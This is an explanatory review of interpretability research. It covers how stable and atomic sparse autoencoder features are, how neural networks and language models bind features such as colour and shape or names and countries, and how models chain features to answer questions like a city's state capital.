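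A dictionary does not need a "red triangle" latent to identify red triangles, since "red" and "triangle" will both be active. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as a set of inputs and ask when a group of latents is active together on exactly that set. As in any combinatorial code, such groups could in principle identify many more concepts than the dictionary has latents. But different groups may be active on the same inputs, and some concepts match no group. For example, if three inputs lie on a line in activation space, any group of ReLU latents that is active on the outer two is also active on the middle one.

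### Latents as basic units

Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs find what they call canonical units, meaning a set of features that is unique, complete (none are missing) and atomic (none are made of smaller features).

To test completeness, they trained eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents on the same layer of GPT-2 Small and moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. If the reconstruction improved, the added latent supplied something the smaller dictionary lacked. If it got worse, the latent duplicated information already there. Each larger dictionary contained latents of both types, so the smaller ones were incomplete as well as coarse.

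Researchers tested whether an SAE's latents were atomic by training a second SAE on the directions in the first one's dictionary. This "meta-SAE" broke many latents into interpretable parts. A latent for Einstein, for example, was approximately the sum of parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The parts resembled latents in smaller dictionaries.

This is good evidence that latents in large SAEs aren't atomic, but it doesn't establish that the model has no atomic features. Absorption would produce the same result. If Einstein always activates "scientist", training for sparsity favours merging the two directions, and a meta-SAE could then separate them. The parts might therefore be closer to the model's features than the original latents are. But the meta-SAE has the same weakness as the original SAE, because it is also trained for reconstruction and sparsity rather than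 to find what the model uses.

Even SAEs with the same dictionary size can learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random initial weights. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the latents were shared between runs. Top-K SAEs varied more between runs than ReLU SAEs with an activation penalty, even at the same sparsity. They concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space rather than a list of the features a model truly uses.

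The 70 percent that differ may matter less than you would expect from their number. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each latent was to have a similar counterpart in another run. The stable latents carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next token. The unstable ones individually had little effect and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text.

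Gerasimov and colleagues also found that groups of unstable latents can cover the same small region of activation space in different ways. Suppose a model represents the months on a circle. One SAE might cover the plane of the circle with three latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each latent is 60 degrees from its nearest counterparts in the other SAE, so their cosine similarity is 0.5. Paulo and Belrose used a threshold of 0.7, so none of the latents would count as shared, even though both sets span the same plane. Here the plane is a better candidate for a basic unit than any of the latents.

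### SAEs on untrained networks

One of Bricken's worries was that features might merely cluster the data. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested part of this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training SAEs on networks that had learned nothing. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced their weights with random numbers of similar size.

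Heap and colleagues then scored the latents with a common automatic method. A language model reads texts on which a latent is active and writes an explanation. Using only the explanation, it then judges whether marked tokens in other texts activate the latent. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores separated the two better in small models, which agrees with the finding of Bricken and colleagues for one-layer transformers. In a control where the trained model received a new random vector for every occurrence of a token, the latents scored close to chance.

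Latents from a random transformer may be easy to explain because the network still starts every occurrence of a token from the same vector, and its layers only add to that vector. An SAE can therefore find latents such as "the token *cat*". Heap and colleagues found that latents in the random networks did tend to respond to one or a few tokens, even in later layers. In the trained networks, latents responded to a wider range of tokens as depth increased, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract features.

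The clustering charge is therefore correct about the evidence that researchers often cite. An SAE can produce latents with good explanations from a random network, which has learned nothing, so explanation scores cannot show that a latent reflects learned computation. But latents become broader in the deeper layers of trained networks and not in those of random networks, so not all latents in trained networks are of the kind that a random network produces.

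### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that unstable dictionaries are compatible with a fixed set of basic features, which they call atoms. They assume that a model has M atoms and represents every input exactly as a sum of at most K of them, each with a positive strength. They also need two conditions:

- Different sparse combinations of atoms produce clearly different vectors, so a vector determines which atoms are active and how strongly.
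- Every combination of K atoms occurs in the data, with strengths that vary freely.

They prove that the atoms are then the only dictionary, apart from their order, that reproduces every vector exactly with M latents and at most K active. An exact dictionary of any size needs at least K active latents on some inputs, and one with fewer than M latents needs at least 2K. For example, if a model had a million atoms and used 50 at a time, a dictionary with even one fewer latent would need at least 100 active latents on some inputs. The theorem doesn't rule out larger dictionaries that use K or more latents at a time.

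In the coloured-shapes example, nine composite latents can reproduce every object with one active latent instead of two only because colours and shapes are either on or off. If a model represents a blue square as blue at strength 1 and square at strength 2, the closest the "blue square" latent can get is 1.5 of each. Adding composite latents for other ratios would help, but no finite number would cover every ratio. Composite latents can therefore be exact only if strengths are fixed or vary together.

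Variation in feature strength also limits absorption. If "starts with S" has strength 3 and "short" has strength 2, a merged latent can supply 2 of each, but the general latent must still fire at strength 1. If the strengths are reversed, exact absorption would require the general latent to have an activation of −1, which an SAE does not allow. In the toy model of Chanin and colleagues, all active features had strength 1, so the general latent could stay off when the merged latent fired. Peng and colleagues assume that the more specific feature is sometimes stronger. Which assumption better describes language models is an empirical question, but the gaps in real latents suggest that strengths are often similar enough for absorption to reduce the loss.

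Real SAEs probably have fewer latents than there are atoms, and they reproduce activations only approximately. For this case, Peng and colleagues prove a "recovery principle": a small dictionary finds the most common atoms, and larger ones add rarer atoms to them. More exactly, a dictionary with m latents recovers atom i if

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

Here pᵢ is the fraction of inputs on which atom i is active, and T(m) is the sum of these fractions over all atoms rarer than the m-th most common. The constant C does not depend on m or M.

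Intuitively, a common atom is useful on too many inputs to leave out. A small dictionary with "red triangle" but not "red" would do badly on red squares, red stars and other red things.

The guarantee is weak. If the i-th most common atom occurs with frequency proportional to 1/i², the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows only as √m, where m is the dictionary size. Making the dictionary 32 times as large raises that number only about 5.7 times. Simulated SAEs recovered a much larger share of the atoms than the proof guarantees. The proof also assumes that the SAE allows exactly K active latents, that its error is within a constant factor of the best possible, and that no atom always accompanies another.

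The last assumption excludes hierarchies, so Peng and colleagues prove a separate version for families of features such as "pet", "dog" and "cat". A dictionary with only one latent for this family will learn roughly "pet". With two, it will learn the merged latents "pet + dog" and "pet + cat", which Peng and colleagues call molecules, and no single latent will fire for all pets. With three, it can have latents for "pet", "dog" and "cat". The theory therefore predicts that as dictionaries grow, general latents may disappear but should later return.

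### Tests on text-embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a text into a single vector, which a search engine can compare with the vectors of other texts. The team trained Top-K SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on the embeddings of 90 million texts.

If small dictionaries contain atoms, their latents should reappear in larger ones. For each SAE with 4,096 latents, Peng and colleagues looked for directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in the five larger sizes, from 8,192 to 131,072 latents. In the Gemini model, 72.6 percent of the directions had a match in every larger dictionary, and in the Nemotron model 69.4 percent did. When they instead compared the inputs on which latents were active, the figures were 59.7 percent for Gemini and 66.4 percent for Nemotron.

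This result is compatible with the 30 percent of Paulo and Belrose because the two figures concern different latents. Seventy percent of 4,096 is about 2,900 latents, or 2 percent of the largest dictionary. Paulo and Belrose compared two dictionaries of the largest size, and 30 percent of 131,000 is about 39,000 latents. A core of common, stable latents surrounded by many rare, unstable ones would explain both figures. It would also fit Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that stable latents carry most of the information, and Peng and colleagues' finding that common latents were more likely to persist.

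Peng and colleagues also trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five different collections of text. Between 26 and 59 percent of the directions matched across pairs of collections. With principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variation, at most 15 percent matched, and typically about 1 percent. Some of the collections overlapped because they came from dividing the same datasets in more than one way. But the PCA comparison used the same collections, so overlap alone can't explain the difference.

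To test the prediction about hierarchies, they used labelled data on letter prefixes, cities and biological species. On average, latents matched the labels best in the two largest dictionaries, at every level of the hierarchy. In the Gemini model, the latent for the prefix "a" disappeared for many inputs and then returned. The table gives the share of inputs with each longer prefix on which the best latent for "a" was active:

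| Latents | Maximum active | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle row, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" activate on most of those inputs instead, and their directions contain part of the direction for "a". The largest dictionary has latents for the longer prefixes as well as one for "a".

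However, the largest dictionary could also use four times as many latents on each input. When Peng and colleagues let the smaller dictionaries use as many, the general latent no longer disappeared. They suggest that overly strict sparsity may be the main cause of splitting. This is consistent with the theory, which requires the right number of active latents, and with Chanin and colleagues' explanation of absorption. But the return of the latent for "a" is then not clear evidence that dictionary size has an effect. There is also a practical problem, since nobody knows the right number of active latents for a real model.

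The results partly answer the objection that SAEs only cluster the data. When k-means, an ordinary clustering algorithm, divides the texts into more clusters, all the clusters become smaller. Larger SAEs kept about as many broad latents as smaller ones and added narrow latents. A dictionary is therefore more than a finer and finer partition of the data. But stable latents could still reflect the statistics of the text rather than the variables a model uses, just as the latents of random transformers reflected their tokens.

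Peng and colleagues also used the latents of the largest dictionary as stand-ins for atoms. A latent in a smaller dictionary that responded to many uses of "transform" could then be described as a mixture of separate latents for the *Transformers* films, electrical transformers, mathematical transformations and the idea of change. This example shows that a larger dictionary can separate meanings that a smaller one combines, but not that the resulting latents are atomic, since an even larger dictionary might divide them again.

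It is also uncertain whether the results apply to the language models that Bricken and Patel discussed. An embedding model compresses the meaning of a whole text into one vector, whereas a residual stream has a vector for every token and carries information that later layers need to predict the next token. Peng and colleagues call residual streams an obvious next test.

### Dictionaries with a built-in hierarchy

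Other researchers have changed the SAE to preserve general latents. A *Matryoshka SAE* contains several nested dictionaries, each of which must reproduce the activations on its own. For example, the first 2,000 latents might form the smallest dictionary and the first 8,000 the next. If "starts with S" is in the smallest dictionary and "short" is not, that dictionary must use "starts with S" to represent the S in "short".

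Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, report that Matryoshka SAEs substantially reduce splitting, absorption and composite latents, but that many latents are still redundant or vary between runs. They tried to isolate a stable core by repeatedly training these SAEs on a layer of Gemma 2 and keeping only the latents that contributed most to next-token prediction. After seven rounds, 197 latents remained in a dictionary of about 65,000. Each round started with the encoder directions of the latents selected in the previous one, so the SAEs did not discover these 197 independently in each round.

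In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) build the hierarchy in more directly. Each latent can have a parent, and it can be active only when its parent is. They found that this rule alone is not enough to identify real hierarchies. One latent for times such as "today" and "morning" seemed to be the parent of a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat", because it was weakly active on those words too. They therefore train each level of the tree, combined with the levels above it, to reproduce the activations, which pushes a parent's direction to contribute to its children's concepts.

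A hierarchy that appears in a Tree SAE is partly a product of this design, so it is weaker evidence about how the model organises its features. Peng and colleagues found 114,762 parent-child pairs in an ordinary SAE, such as "Music" and "Jazz" or "Jazz" and "John Coltrane". But they identified these pairs from correlations between activations, and some of those correlations may be accidental, like the one between mornings and Republicans.

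## A red circle and a blue square: recording which feature goes with which

A dictionary of features can list what is active in a model's state, but a list does not record which features belong to the same object. Suppose a model represents a picture of a red circle and a blue square by the sum

red + circle + blue + square

A picture of a red square and a blue circle has the same four features as a picture of a red circle and a blue square. The order of addition doesn't matter, so the features also have the same sum, and no readout of that sum can distinguish the two pictures. Recording which features belong together is called *binding*, and how a network could do it is the *binding problem*.

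The eight-neuron code for coloured shapes doesn't record which feature goes with which when it represents two objects at once. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) gives the example of a duck perched on a capybara, whose features have the same sum as those of a capybara perched on a duck.

A network could give every combination its own direction, as composite latents do, but it would have no direction for a combination it had not encountered. Researchers have therefore proposed ways to compute the vector for a combination from the vectors for its parts.

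### Tensor products

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed binding two vectors by multiplying every number in one by every number in the other. The result is a table of numbers called a *tensor product* or outer product. In the notation of Wattenberg and Viégas, binding x and y gives

r = xyᵀ

and multiplying the table by y recovers x, scaled by the squared length of y:

ry = x(yᵀy) = |y|²x

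For example, let red be (1, 0), blue (0, 1), circle (0.6, 0.8) and square (0.8, −0.6). Adding the table for "red circle" to the table for "blue square" gives a table with the rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). For "red square" and "blue circle", the same two rows appear in the opposite order, so the two pictures now have different codes. We can find the colour of the circle by multiplying each row by (0.6, 0.8) number by number and adding up the products within each row. This gives (1, 0), or red, for the first picture and (0, 1), or blue, for the second.

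If each of four colours and four shapes has its own number, the table has 16 cells, one for each object, and is identical to Thorpe's local code. Smolensky's method adds a rule for filling in and querying the cells that also works for pairs that are new to the network. The disadvantage is size, since two vectors of 4,096 numbers produce a table of almost 17 million cells, and binding a third vector multiplies that by 4,096.

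### Random vectors with 10,000 numbers

*Vector symbolic architectures* are a family of schemes that avoid this growth by keeping the bound vector as short as its parts. In one version, every feature has a random vector of 10,000 numbers, each of them +1 or −1. Binding multiplies the first number of one vector by the first number of the other, the second by the second, and so on. This keeps only the diagonal of Smolensky's table. The first four numbers might be:

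- red = (1, −1, 1, −1, …)
- circle = (1, 1, −1, −1, …)
- red ∗ circle = (1, −1, −1, 1, …)

Multiplying the last vector by red again gives circle, because every number in red is 1 when multiplied by itself. The same trick works on a whole picture:

picture = red ∗ circle + blue ∗ square

red ∗ picture = circle + red ∗ blue ∗ square

The leftover term looks like another random vector. To identify the shape, we multiply the result by each known shape's vector and average the 10,000 products. The leftover term typically changes this average by 1/√10,000, or 0.01, so circle scores about 1 and every other shape about 0. A final step replaces the noisy result with the clean vector for circle. If the picture had shown a red square and a blue circle, the same query would have returned square.

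As more pairs are added to the sum, their noise partly cancels, just like interference between overlapping features. With 100 other pairs, the noise typically changes a score by 0.1, so circle would still be easy to pick out from a short list of shapes.

Multiplication ignores order, so duck ∗ capybara doesn't record which animal is on top. Shuffling the numbers in one vector with a fixed permutation P solves this, because duck ∗ P(capybara) differs from capybara ∗ P(duck). Wattenberg and Viégas describe the same scheme for vectors of zeros and ones, where XOR does the binding. XOR gives 1 if two entries differ and 0 if they match, so writing 0 as +1 and 1 as −1 turns it into multiplication.

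The bound vector red ∗ circle is no more similar to red than a random vector is. If a model stored only bound pairs, a readout along the red direction would therefore fail to detect red in a picture of a red circle. Each of the 16 coloured shapes would have its own direction, nearly at right angles to the others, so a probe for red would have to work as it does on the local code.

### How binding could mislead a search for features

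The survey by Wattenberg and Viégas also covers mechanisms that would fit more easily into a transformer. In the table, x and y are the vectors to bind, t is the vector at a token, P is the shuffle, and the other capital letters are fixed matrices.

| Mechanism | Formula | Possible problem for a search |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix binding | Ax + By | The same feature appears in several directions |
| Compressed tensor product | A short version of xyᵀ | Every pair of features may have its own direction |
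| XOR | x ⊕ P(y) | The code for a pair resembles neither part |
| Pointer | t + Ap, where p encodes a position | The added vector refers to a place in the text, not a property |
| Shared identifier | Ct₁ ≈ Ct₂ if two tokens belong together | The identifier may have no meaning outside one text |

In matrix binding, each matrix acts as a slot. A model could represent the first picture as A(red + circle) + B(blue + square). If A and B are random rotations, they turn "red" into two unrelated directions, and a linear readout can check each slot separately. The slots share the same space, so more slots mean more interference. Attention does something similar when it takes information from an earlier token, multiplies it by a matrix and adds it to the current token. The match isn't exact, because the matrices of different attention heads may not keep their outputs apart.

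A sparse autoencoder trained on such vectors would probably learn a latent for "red in slot A" and another for "red in slot B". Wattenberg and Viégas call these *echo features*. A researcher could easily mistake them for two different features, or for feature splitting. Researchers might recognise echoes by looking for a single matrix that turns many latents into their partners.

Echoes could also make steering fail. Suppose a layer adds A times the previous token's vector to each token, and a researcher trains a probe for toxic text on the last word of each prompt. If the last word is harmless and the word before it is toxic, the probe will find the direction A × toxic. This direction may predict toxic replies well, but the model's output might depend more on the toxicity of the current word. Removing A × toxic alone would then have little effect, and an effective edit would have to subtract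 the right amounts of both toxic and A × toxic. This complicates Bricken's test of whether features predict behaviour, since an edit might fail only because the researcher chose the wrong echo.

Compressed tensor products could cause a more serious problem, because a thousand features form a million ordered pairs, each with its own direction. A dictionary might learn "inspiring" and "architecture" but miss "inspiring architecture" because the pair is too rare in the training data. Wattenberg and Viégas call such hidden codes *dark matter*. They point out that Bricken and colleagues found separate latents for prepositions in scientific text and in poetry, but no general one for English prepositions. One would expect this if the dictionary had learned products of simpler features, but other explanations of feature splitting predict it too. Wattenberg and Viégas present all of these problems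 as conjectures to test.

### Binding vectors in language models

A transformer has an advantage over the schemes that fit a whole picture into one vector, because it keeps a separate vector for every token. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied how models use this. In their main task, a short text says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and the model has to name the city where Bob lives. They propose that the model adds a *binding vector* to each name and each country:

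- Alice + n₁, France + c₁
- Bob + n₂, Thailand + c₂

The vectors n₁ and c₁ form a pair, and so do n₂ and c₂. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose binding vector matches his.

This works only because the tokens have separate vectors. If the model added these vectors together, the sum would contain both names, both countries and all four binding vectors, and would be the same if Alice and Bob changed places. Adding a binding vector labels each token's vector, but the model needs another operation to compare the labels. Feng and Steinhardt suspect that attention does this, since an attention score comes from multiplying the vectors at two tokens.

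To test the idea, they averaged the difference between the vectors of second-mentioned and first-mentioned countries over 500 samples. This gives an estimate of c₂ − c₁. Adding it to France and subtracting it from Thailand should exchange the two labels, so that the model places Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. They did the same for the names, using LLaMA-30b, a model with about 30 billion parameters. The table shows how often the model's answer still agreed with the original text:

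| Labels exchanged | Question about first person | Question about second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries | 0% | 3% |
| Names | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

These scores compare only the countries in the text and correct for the model's preference for later ones. Exchanging both sets of labels restored the correct pairs, as the theory predicts. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, so the result depends on the particular directions, not just on disturbing the model. These interventions are stronger evidence than a successful probe would be.

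The binding vectors that serve as labels don't depend much on what they label. In a version with three people, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the binding vectors with vectors from other tasks. The model answered correctly 88 percent of the time with the original task's vectors, 80 percent with vectors from a task about favourite foods, and 71 percent with vectors from a task about coloured shapes. With random vectors it scored 31 percent, close to the 33 percent expected from guessing. Mixtures of binding vectors also worked as labels, but the model confused labels that were too similar.

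The exchanges worked better in larger models of both families tested, LLaMA and Pythia. But the mechanism isn't universal. In a multiple-choice task, a model had to keep track of which letter stood for "Positive" and which for "Negative". Copying the activations at the end of an option from a prompt with the letters reversed almost completely switched the model's answers, even though the tokens at those positions were the same in both prompts. If those activations had carried only the option's meaning and an abstract label, copying them would have changed nothing, so the model must have stored the letter together with the option.

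Feng and Steinhardt also held the activations at later tokens fixed during these experiments, so their results concern how a model uses the labels, not how it creates them.

### What the labels encode

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, traced the labels to a small subspace of the activations that mainly encodes the order in which entities are mentioned. In the example, n₂ and c₂ would mean roughly "second". *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that studies commonly find such codes. Models form them in middle layers at the tokens for each entity, then pass the relevant one to the final token, where it helps retrieve the answer.

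Order of mention differs from position in the text. When Feng and Steinhardt made the model treat the two names as if they had swapped positions, its answers hardly changed. Each name apparently kept the label it had received earlier.

This makes one of the problems in the survey less worrying. A sparse autoencoder could learn a direction for "second in the list" because it recurs across texts, whereas an identifier chosen at random for each text would give it nothing consistent to learn. A researcher still could not tell from the label "second" what the second item was. Dai and colleagues studied only questions that give an entity and ask for its attribute, and they say that natural text still needs to be tested.

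### Longer lists need more than order

Two or three pairs are easy to keep in order. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used lists of up to 20 groups and found that order of mention explains only part of what models do. They designed pairs of texts to separate three kinds of information:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | What does Tim love? |
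| Text 2 | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | What does Ann love? |

They ran a model on both texts and copied the residual stream at the last token of text 2 into text 1, just before the layer that retrieves the answer. What the model then answers depends on what the copied vector contains:

- If it contains a position ("second"), the answer is jam.
- If it contains the name in the question ("Ann"), the answer is ale. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this the *lexical* mechanism.
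- If it contains a pointer to the answer ("the token *pie*"), the answer is pie. They call this the *reflexive* mechanism.

They found a mixture of all three in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 2B, position almost entirely determined the answer at the beginning and end of a 20-group list, but accounted for only about 20 percent of answers in the middle. Many of the remaining answers came from groups close to the copied position, as if the model encoded position only approximately.

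The choice between the other two mechanisms depends on word order. In "Tim loves tea", the token "tea" comes after "Tim", so attention can copy Tim's name to it, and the model can later find "tea" by searching for Tim. A question about who loves tea is harder, because a transformer's attention only reads from the current and earlier tokens and so can't copy "tea" back to "Tim". For such questions, the models relied more on the direct pointer.

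A pointer to an answer is hard to distinguish from the answer itself, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed text 2 to make its answer "cod", which doesn't appear in text 1. When they copied the vector from the layer before retrieval, the model did not answer "cod", because the vector contained a pointer and text 1 had no "cod" for it to point to. When they copied the vector from the next layer, the model did answer "cod", because that vector contained the answer itself.

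They then combined the mechanisms in a formula that gives every group i a score:

score(i) = position term + lexical term + reflexive term

The position term is a bell curve around the copied position, and the curve is wider for groups in the middle of the list. The lexical and reflexive terms each raise the score of a single group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted the formula to the results of their interventions on Gemma 2 2B and compared its predicted probabilities with the model's on a scale where 1 means identical. The formula scored 0.95 on average. A version that used only an exact position scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating all groups as equally likely, because it assigns all the probability to one group, which is often the wrong one. A version that kept all three terms but replaced the bell curve with an exact position scored 0.85.

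The 0.95 applies to averaged probabilities on one kind of task, and does not mean that the formula predicts 95 percent of individual answers. A plain sum also leaves out interactions between the three signals. For instance, the lexical signal becomes stronger when it points near the copied position. Still, the comparison makes it unlikely that models rely on a single label for order, except in short lists.

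Text between the groups weakens the system further. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues added about 10,000 tokens of filler, information about position almost disappeared for the first half of the list, apart from the first group, and the lexical mechanism weakened too. They suggest this may help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long inputs.

Models also seem to have slots like those of matrix binding. According to *Slot Machines* (2026), language models most reliably represent the entity that the text is currently describing and the one before it, in directions nearly at right angles to each other, so the vector for "the current entity has this trait" is not similar to the vector for "the previous entity has this trait". These would be echo features, and a dictionary could learn the same trait twice, once for each slot. The models could use the previous entity's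 slot for only a limited range of tasks, such as working out sequence order or detecting a conflict. Newer frontier models handled a task that exposed this limit, but it isn't clear whether they use the slot better or avoid it.

### Pictures and captions

OpenAI's CLIP model turns a picture or a caption into a single vector and is trained to give matching pictures and captions similar vectors. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) cites studies in which CLIP and similar models treat their input like a bag of words and do not reliably match attributes to objects. If a caption's vector were the sum of its words' vectors, "a red circle and a blue square" and "a red square and a blue circle" would have the same vector and fit any picture equally well.

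*Formalizing the Binding Problem* objects that these studies rely mainly on linear probes, which can miss binding information that is present. A simple example shows how. Suppose that every picture contains one red and one blue object, one of them a circle and the other a square, side by side. A model records two yes-or-no features:

- a: the red object is on the left.
- b: the circle is on the left.

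The red object is the circle if a and b are both on or both off, so the features determine the binding. But a linear readout can't separate "both on or both off" from the other two cases, for the same reason it couldn't select black circles and white triangles in the eight-neuron code. At best it gets three of the four cases right.

A more powerful probe has its own problem, because it could combine a and b itself even if the model never does. The objection may also matter less for CLIP's main task. CLIP scores a caption by its similarity to the picture, which for any given caption amounts to a weighted sum of the numbers in the picture's vector. That vector might contain binding information that no weighted sum can extract, but it wouldn't help CLIP choose between the two captions.

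The contrast with language models suggests that CLIP's difficulty comes partly from using a single vector. Additive labels work when each part has its own token, but CLIP has to compress the whole image into one vector before comparing it with a caption. To keep the color-shape pairs apart, CLIP would need something like a product or separate slots. Wattenberg and Viégas mention a 2022 study that looked for vector symbolic binding in CLIP, with largely negative results.

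### Do networks need structured symbols?

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn used a similar problem to argue against neural networks as a theory of the mind. They observed that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think that Ann loves Pete can also think that Pete loves Ann. Classical theories explain this with structured symbols. Both thoughts contain the same symbols in different roles, and mental processes respond to those roles. A set of active features doesn't include roles. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that a network without structured symbols can't explain why thought is systematic, and that a network with them only implements the classical theory.

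Smolensky's tensor products were part of his reply. Binding "Ann" to a vector for "lover" and "Pete" to a vector for "loved", then adding the results, gives a different code from the one produced by swapping the roles. Smolensky accepted that thought has structure, but argued that a description in symbols is only approximate and that the exact laws concern the activity of the network's units. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected that a written sentence contains its words, whereas a tensor product does not contain "Ann" as a separate part. They argued that a word that isn't present as a separate part can't cause anything.

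The experiments on language models weaken this objection. Feng and Steinhardt changed only the binding vector within a token's activations, and the model's answers changed as predicted. The binding vector therefore has its own effect on what the model does, even though it is spread over the same numbers as the name or country.

Another part of the classical argument is harder to answer. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted systematic thought to follow from how the mind is built, rather than being just one of many things a network could learn. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, tested what makes networks learn it. They trained small transformers on sequences with the pattern ABA or ABB. A network saw one complete example, such as "cup sun sun", then two new tokens, and had to complete the same pattern.

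To check whether a network represented the roles A and B independently of the tokens, Li and Webb averaged the residual stream at the third token of many examples to get one vector for each role. They then subtracted one vector, added the other, and measured how often the network's answer switched to the one for the opposite pattern, which they call the *flip rate*.

The flip rate depended strongly on the training data. It was near 0 with 200 training examples and 100 percent with 100,000. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens and two patterns, the networks solved new sequences correctly but had a flip rate of only 5 percent. Training on ten patterns with the same vocabulary raised it to 95 percent. When every token had only one role in training, the flip rate was near 0, although the networks answered almost perfectly on sequences like those in training. Some of these networks failed when the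 tokens changed roles.

Architecture mattered much less. Li and Webb removed several elements of the transformer's design that might favour symbolic processing, but the flip rate stayed between about 90 and 100 percent. They also found the same signs of abstract roles in plain multilayer perceptrons, and similar effects of data diversity on binding vectors in another task.

The networks were small and the tasks artificial, so these results may not carry over to large language models. They show that ordinary networks can learn abstract roles without a special design, which supports Smolensky's view. But a network can also reach high accuracy without learning these roles. Nothing in the architecture prevents this, so Fodor and Pylyshyn's demand for a guarantee is still unmet. It is also unclear whether people meet this demand because of how their minds are designed or because they learn from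 more varied experience.

### Binding and Turing completeness

Bricken told Patel that the picture of features resembled "good old-fashioned AI", and he had vector symbolic architectures in mind. In these, he said, a network combines vectors by adding them and binds them with an operation such as XOR. Querying a bound pair with one member returns the other. He compared this to the keys and values in attention. He also said that the two operations make a Turing-complete system, which can represent any data structure if it has enough nested hierarchy.

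A system is Turing complete if it can carry out any computation that a computer with unlimited memory could. Adding and binding are enough to build a data structure and look things up in it, but not to run a program. To do that, a system must also clean up the noise after each lookup, choose its next step based on what it just read, and repeat this for as long as the program requires.

The memory must also be unlimited. A vector of 10,000 numbers that are each +1 or −1 has a finite number of possible states, 2^10,000. Adding more bound pairs doesn't avoid this limit, because noise eventually hides the answer. A transformer also has a fixed number of layers, so a computation that needs more steps has to continue in the text the model writes.

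Even under ideal conditions, Turing completeness concerns what a system could compute with the right instructions. It doesn't show that training finds them. Wattenberg and Viégas describe the evidence for vector symbolic binding in trained networks as mixed: the search in CLIP found little, older recurrent networks showed some signs of tensor products, and language models show indications of computing XORs of features. A model could compute an XOR without using it to bind anything.

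The mechanisms with the best causal evidence in language models are simpler than the ones Bricken described. Models add labels to tokens, copy information from one token to another and use attention to find a match. These mechanisms resemble variables and values in a program closely enough that his comparison is reasonable. But Feng and Steinhardt tested flat lists of pairs and triples, as did Gur-Arieh and colleagues. Their experiments do not establish whether a model can bind one structure inside another, as "Ann thinks that Pete loves pie" requires. Bricken's claim about arbitrary data structures depends on this kind of nesting.

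## Capitals, sums and line lengths: how one feature is turned into another

Labels and pointers let a model move information from one token to another, but it also has to work out things the text doesn't contain. In Patel's description, the model does this by turning one feature into another. Researchers have traced this in detail for three tasks: recalling a capital, adding two numbers and deciding where to end a line of text. Single directions explain much of the first task, while the other two depend on circles and more complicated curves.

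### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

A model could complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" by recalling a direct link from Dallas to Austin, or by first working out that Dallas is in Texas. In 2025, Lindsey and others at Anthropic investigated this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to the summary in *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026), the model answers through an internal representation of "Texas", and replacing it with "California" changes the answer to Sacramento. If the model had only the direct link, changing the state would have had no effect.

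Zahedi and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google with 34 layers. They asked about 46 American cities and 51 foreign ones, and kept the 25 American and 30 foreign questions that the model answered correctly. Many of its wrong answers gave the intermediate step, such as "Florida" for the capital of the state containing Tampa.

To find a direction for each state, they used the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens. For every word, it estimates which small change at a given layer would most increase the model's tendency to say that word, averaged over many texts. The swap then removes the old word's direction from the vector h and adds the new one:

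h_new = h − (h · Texas) Texas + s |h · Texas| California

If Texas is (1, 0, 0), California is (0, 1, 0) and h is (4, 0, 3), a swap with s = 1 gives (0, 4, 3). Zahedi and colleagues used s = 4, which gives (0, 16, 3), so the California component is four times as large as the Texas component it replaced.

At the token "Dallas", these swaps produced the new state's capital in 92 percent of 40 American pairs. For foreign cities, swapping the country worked in 98 percent of pairs. Random changes never worked. Swapping the direction for Dallas with that for another city worked less often, in 65 percent of American and 85 percent of foreign pairs, so the later steps seem to depend mainly on the state or country.

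For the foreign cities, the capital became readable at the last token of the question at the same layer as the country or earlier in 77 percent of cases. These lens readings alone would suggest that the model had memorised a direct link from city to capital, but such a link would not respond to a change of country.

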